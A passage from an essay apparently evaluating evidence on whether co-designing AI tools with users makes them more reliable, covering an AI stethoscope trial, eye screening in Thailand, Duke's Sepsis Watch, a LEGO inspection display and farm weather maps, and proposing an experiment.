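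The two results are also hard to reconcile. If each examination was of a different patient with an average risk of heart failure, and the device multiplied diagnoses by 2.33, total diagnoses in those practices would have risen by about 2.4%, just above the top of the trial's interval. Doctors probably chose patients at higher risk than average, which would make the expected rise even larger. The device may well help, but it probably multiplies diagnoses among the people examined by less than 2.33.

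A separate study that Hinze describes provides better evidence that the technology can work. In it, 357 patients aged 50 or over were examined with both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI one. The AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of moderate-to-severe valve disease and the ordinary one 46.2%, but the AI one gave more false alarms. Only 13 patients had audible disease, so those percentages amount to 12 patients against 6. Some of the researchers were current or former employees of the manufacturer. Trained coordinators used the AI stethoscope instead of family doctors, so the study couldn't have revealed the problems that emerged in TRICORDER.

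TRICORDER tested implementation by comparing practices that had the stethoscope with practices that didn't. It didn't vary whether doctors had helped to develop the device, so it can't show whether their involvement makes a device more reliable in use. Watching a few practices at work would probably have revealed the extra steps and the trouble with the records. Fixing those problems is harder, because the stethoscope's maker can't redesign the health service's record systems by itself.

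### Finding the problems late, and looking for them early

Two older hospital projects show what developers learn by studying use at different stages. Google studied use late in its project to screen people with diabetes in Thailand for eye disease. Its model already performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs when Emma Beede and colleagues observed nurses using it in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

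Many nurses had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms they couldn't darken. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because they didn't meet its quality standard. Under the study's rules, those patients had to see a specialist, so someone with healthy eyes could lose a day's work travelling to a hospital. Slow internet connections delayed the results, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

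From an engineering standpoint, it is sensible for the model not to grade poor photographs, because this keeps its error rate down. In the clinics, it shifted the burden onto patients and nurses. In response, Google's team left the model unchanged but altered the procedure around it, having eye specialists review the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding whether a hospital visit was necessary.

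Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed up in 2022 with a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The model detected 91% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the same images. This is good evidence that the model works on real patients. The study didn't include a comparison group of clinics using the old procedure, so we can't tell from it how much the nurses' complaints improved the service.

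*"The Human Body is a Black Box"* (2020), by Mark Sendak and colleagues, describes Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Developers and clinicians at Duke University Hospital worked on it together from the start. Clinicians were already tired of automatic alerts, so a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched a dashboard and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. The doctor still decided whether the patient had sepsis.

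Involving users early didn't reveal all the work the tool would require. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the tool's introduction and found that the nurses were doing a good deal of work that the design hadn't included. For example, they read the patient's chart before phoning and learned to judge when a busy doctor could take the call. Much of the tool's usefulness depended on this work.

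Those two accounts describe how the hospital built and introduced the tool, but they don't compare patients whose care involved it with similar patients whose care didn't. Valan and colleagues later tested the model on records of more than 200,000 emergency visits at another American health system, and reported in 2025 that it predicted sepsis well there too. That test involved no nurses or phone calls, so it supports the model's accuracy but provides little evidence about the arrangement that Duke's clinicians helped to design.

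Duke's timing may have been better, since it could decide who would receive the warnings before the tool went live, while Google had to repair a procedure that was already inconveniencing patients. But the projects differed in almost everything else, including the disease, the country and the staff, so comparing them doesn't establish this. In both, the strongest later evidence concerns the model's accuracy.

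### A table display for factory workers

Elmqvist and colleagues describe five more recent cases, in education, creative work, Wikipedia, farming and manufacturing. In the manufacturing case, researchers worked with quality inspectors at LEGO, who measure bricks to catch production errors. The inspectors must recognise each piece and work out its orientation before they know where to measure. In workshops, they told the researchers that many errors came from pieces that are almost symmetrical.

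The researchers showed the inspectors several ways for an AI to point out where to measure. The inspectors rejected augmented-reality glasses and asked for an ordinary display. After some experiments, the team settled on a screen built into the table. An inspector puts a brick on the table, and arrows show her where to measure it.

Their choice seems to have helped the AI as well, since the researchers found that it had much more trouble recognising a piece in somebody's hand than one lying still on a table. The inspectors' remark about symmetrical pieces led the researchers to generate extra training images of them from the factory's design files. So the inspectors affected what the model learned, although the researchers chose the technical methods alone.

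The inspectors reported less need to consult manuals and supervisors. Elmqvist and colleagues expect the company and its workers to benefit from fewer errors, but they acknowledge that nobody evaluated the system over the long term. They give no error rates for the table display, the glasses or the old method. The case is therefore good evidence that users can point developers to a better design, but it does little to show that the design made inspections more reliable.

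The other cases have similar limits. Five editors took part in a preliminary test of the Wikipedia tool, which highlights sentences where an editor might add a link, and all of them had already been involved in developing AI for Wikipedia. Elmqvist and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the five cases that early participation saves money later by preventing expensive mistakes. That is plausible, but they don't compare the cost of the workshops with an estimate of what the mistakes would have cost. They acknowledge that they chose the cases as illustrations and that their own commitment to participatory design may bias them towards it.

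### When users prefer something worse

The farming case shows how a reasonable preference could reduce performance. A Danish company built an AI that forecasts the weather for individual fields and maps the probability of rain. Its maps were more accurate than the ones farmers knew, but they looked blurred, and the company found that people might take the blur as a sign of poor quality. It compromised between giving farmers the sharp maps they expected and showing the uncertainty in the forecast.

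Suppose spraying a field just before rain wastes $1,000 of chemicals, and waiting a day costs $200. The farmer should wait whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A sharp map that shows rain only when it is more likely than not will mark a field with a 30% chance of rain as dry. If she trusts the map and sprays, her expected loss is $300 instead of $200. She might still be better off with the sharp map if she would otherwise have ignored the forecast. Elmqvist and colleagues call the new maps an improvement, but they report no test of the decisions farmers made with each kind.

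Experiments have found the same conflict between liking a design and benefiting from it. In *To Trust or to Think*, the 2021 study of cognitive forcing, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. A developer who had let them choose would have dropped those designs. However, two later medical experiments found no overall benefit from making physicians answer first, so the participants' ratings may have been a better guide to the designs' value than the 2021 results suggested.

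Some of the negative results in Abelein and Paech's review concern performance. In one study, involving users in defining a system was associated with poorer data quality, perhaps because the users lacked technical knowledge. Another found four negative correlations between participation and measures of project performance, such as keeping to schedule and budget. These are only correlations, and participation takes time even when it improves the product, but they are a reason to test users' proposals before adopting them. The weather company could give farmers both kinds of map for past days, ask when they would spray, and count the losses.

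### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that compares co-designed AI with AI that engineers built alone for the same task. The nearest precedent is a 1997 field experiment, *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness*, which varied how much say people had in the design of a payroll input screen. It reported that their measured performance and satisfaction both rose when they had more say. The design is worth copying, but the result deserves little weight because James Hunton, one of the paper's authors, later had many other papers retracted after his university found that he had fabricated data.

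A modern version could start with one general-purpose model and one task, such as picking out the patients in a GP surgery's records who need a heart scan. About 20 development teams would each get the same budget. Half would spend part of it working with doctors and patients, from choosing the cases to testing the result. The others would spend that part on more data and technical tests, because that is what developers give up when they involve users. Building 20 medical devices would be too expensive, but a small team can now adapt a language model in weeks.

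The researchers would then give the finished tools to surgeries that had taken no part in the development, without telling them how each tool was made. This would show whether participation had produced a better tool. The doctors who had taken part would also use the tools they had helped to design. If they did better than doctors at the other surgeries with the same tool, they would have gained something from the process, such as knowledge of the tool's weaknesses. If they used it more but also accepted more of its errors, their sense of ownership would have made them less careful.

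The experiment would measure all four outcomes and count every suitable patient, including those for whom the doctor ignored the tool. Otherwise a tool that doctors hardly used could look excellent, as the stethoscope did in the comparison of examined patients. The researchers would also plant some past cases with known answers in training sessions, and update each tool halfway through the experiment.

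The number of teams matters more than the number of patients, because two teams following the same process may build very different tools. If the share of correct decisions varied between such tools with a standard deviation of four percentage points, a study would need about 11 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit from involving users.

Testing whether user involvement improves safety would require a separate and much larger study. If a tool caused one serious error in 1,000 uses and user involvement halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 uses in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly four times as many uses as TRICORDER recorded in a year. Until tools are used that often, a hospital would have to rely on planted cases and reports of near misses.

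If people who had no part in the design made fewer errors with the co-designed tools, developers could justify involving users as a way to make AI more reliable. If only the participants made fewer errors, a company with 10,000 customers would gain little by consulting 20 of them, and each hospital would do better to involve its own staff in adapting the tool. If doctors liked the co-designed tools more and used them more often but didn't get more decisions right, the old finding about business software would hold for AI too. People who think users have a right to a say would still want them involved, but could no longer promise that this would reduce mistakes.
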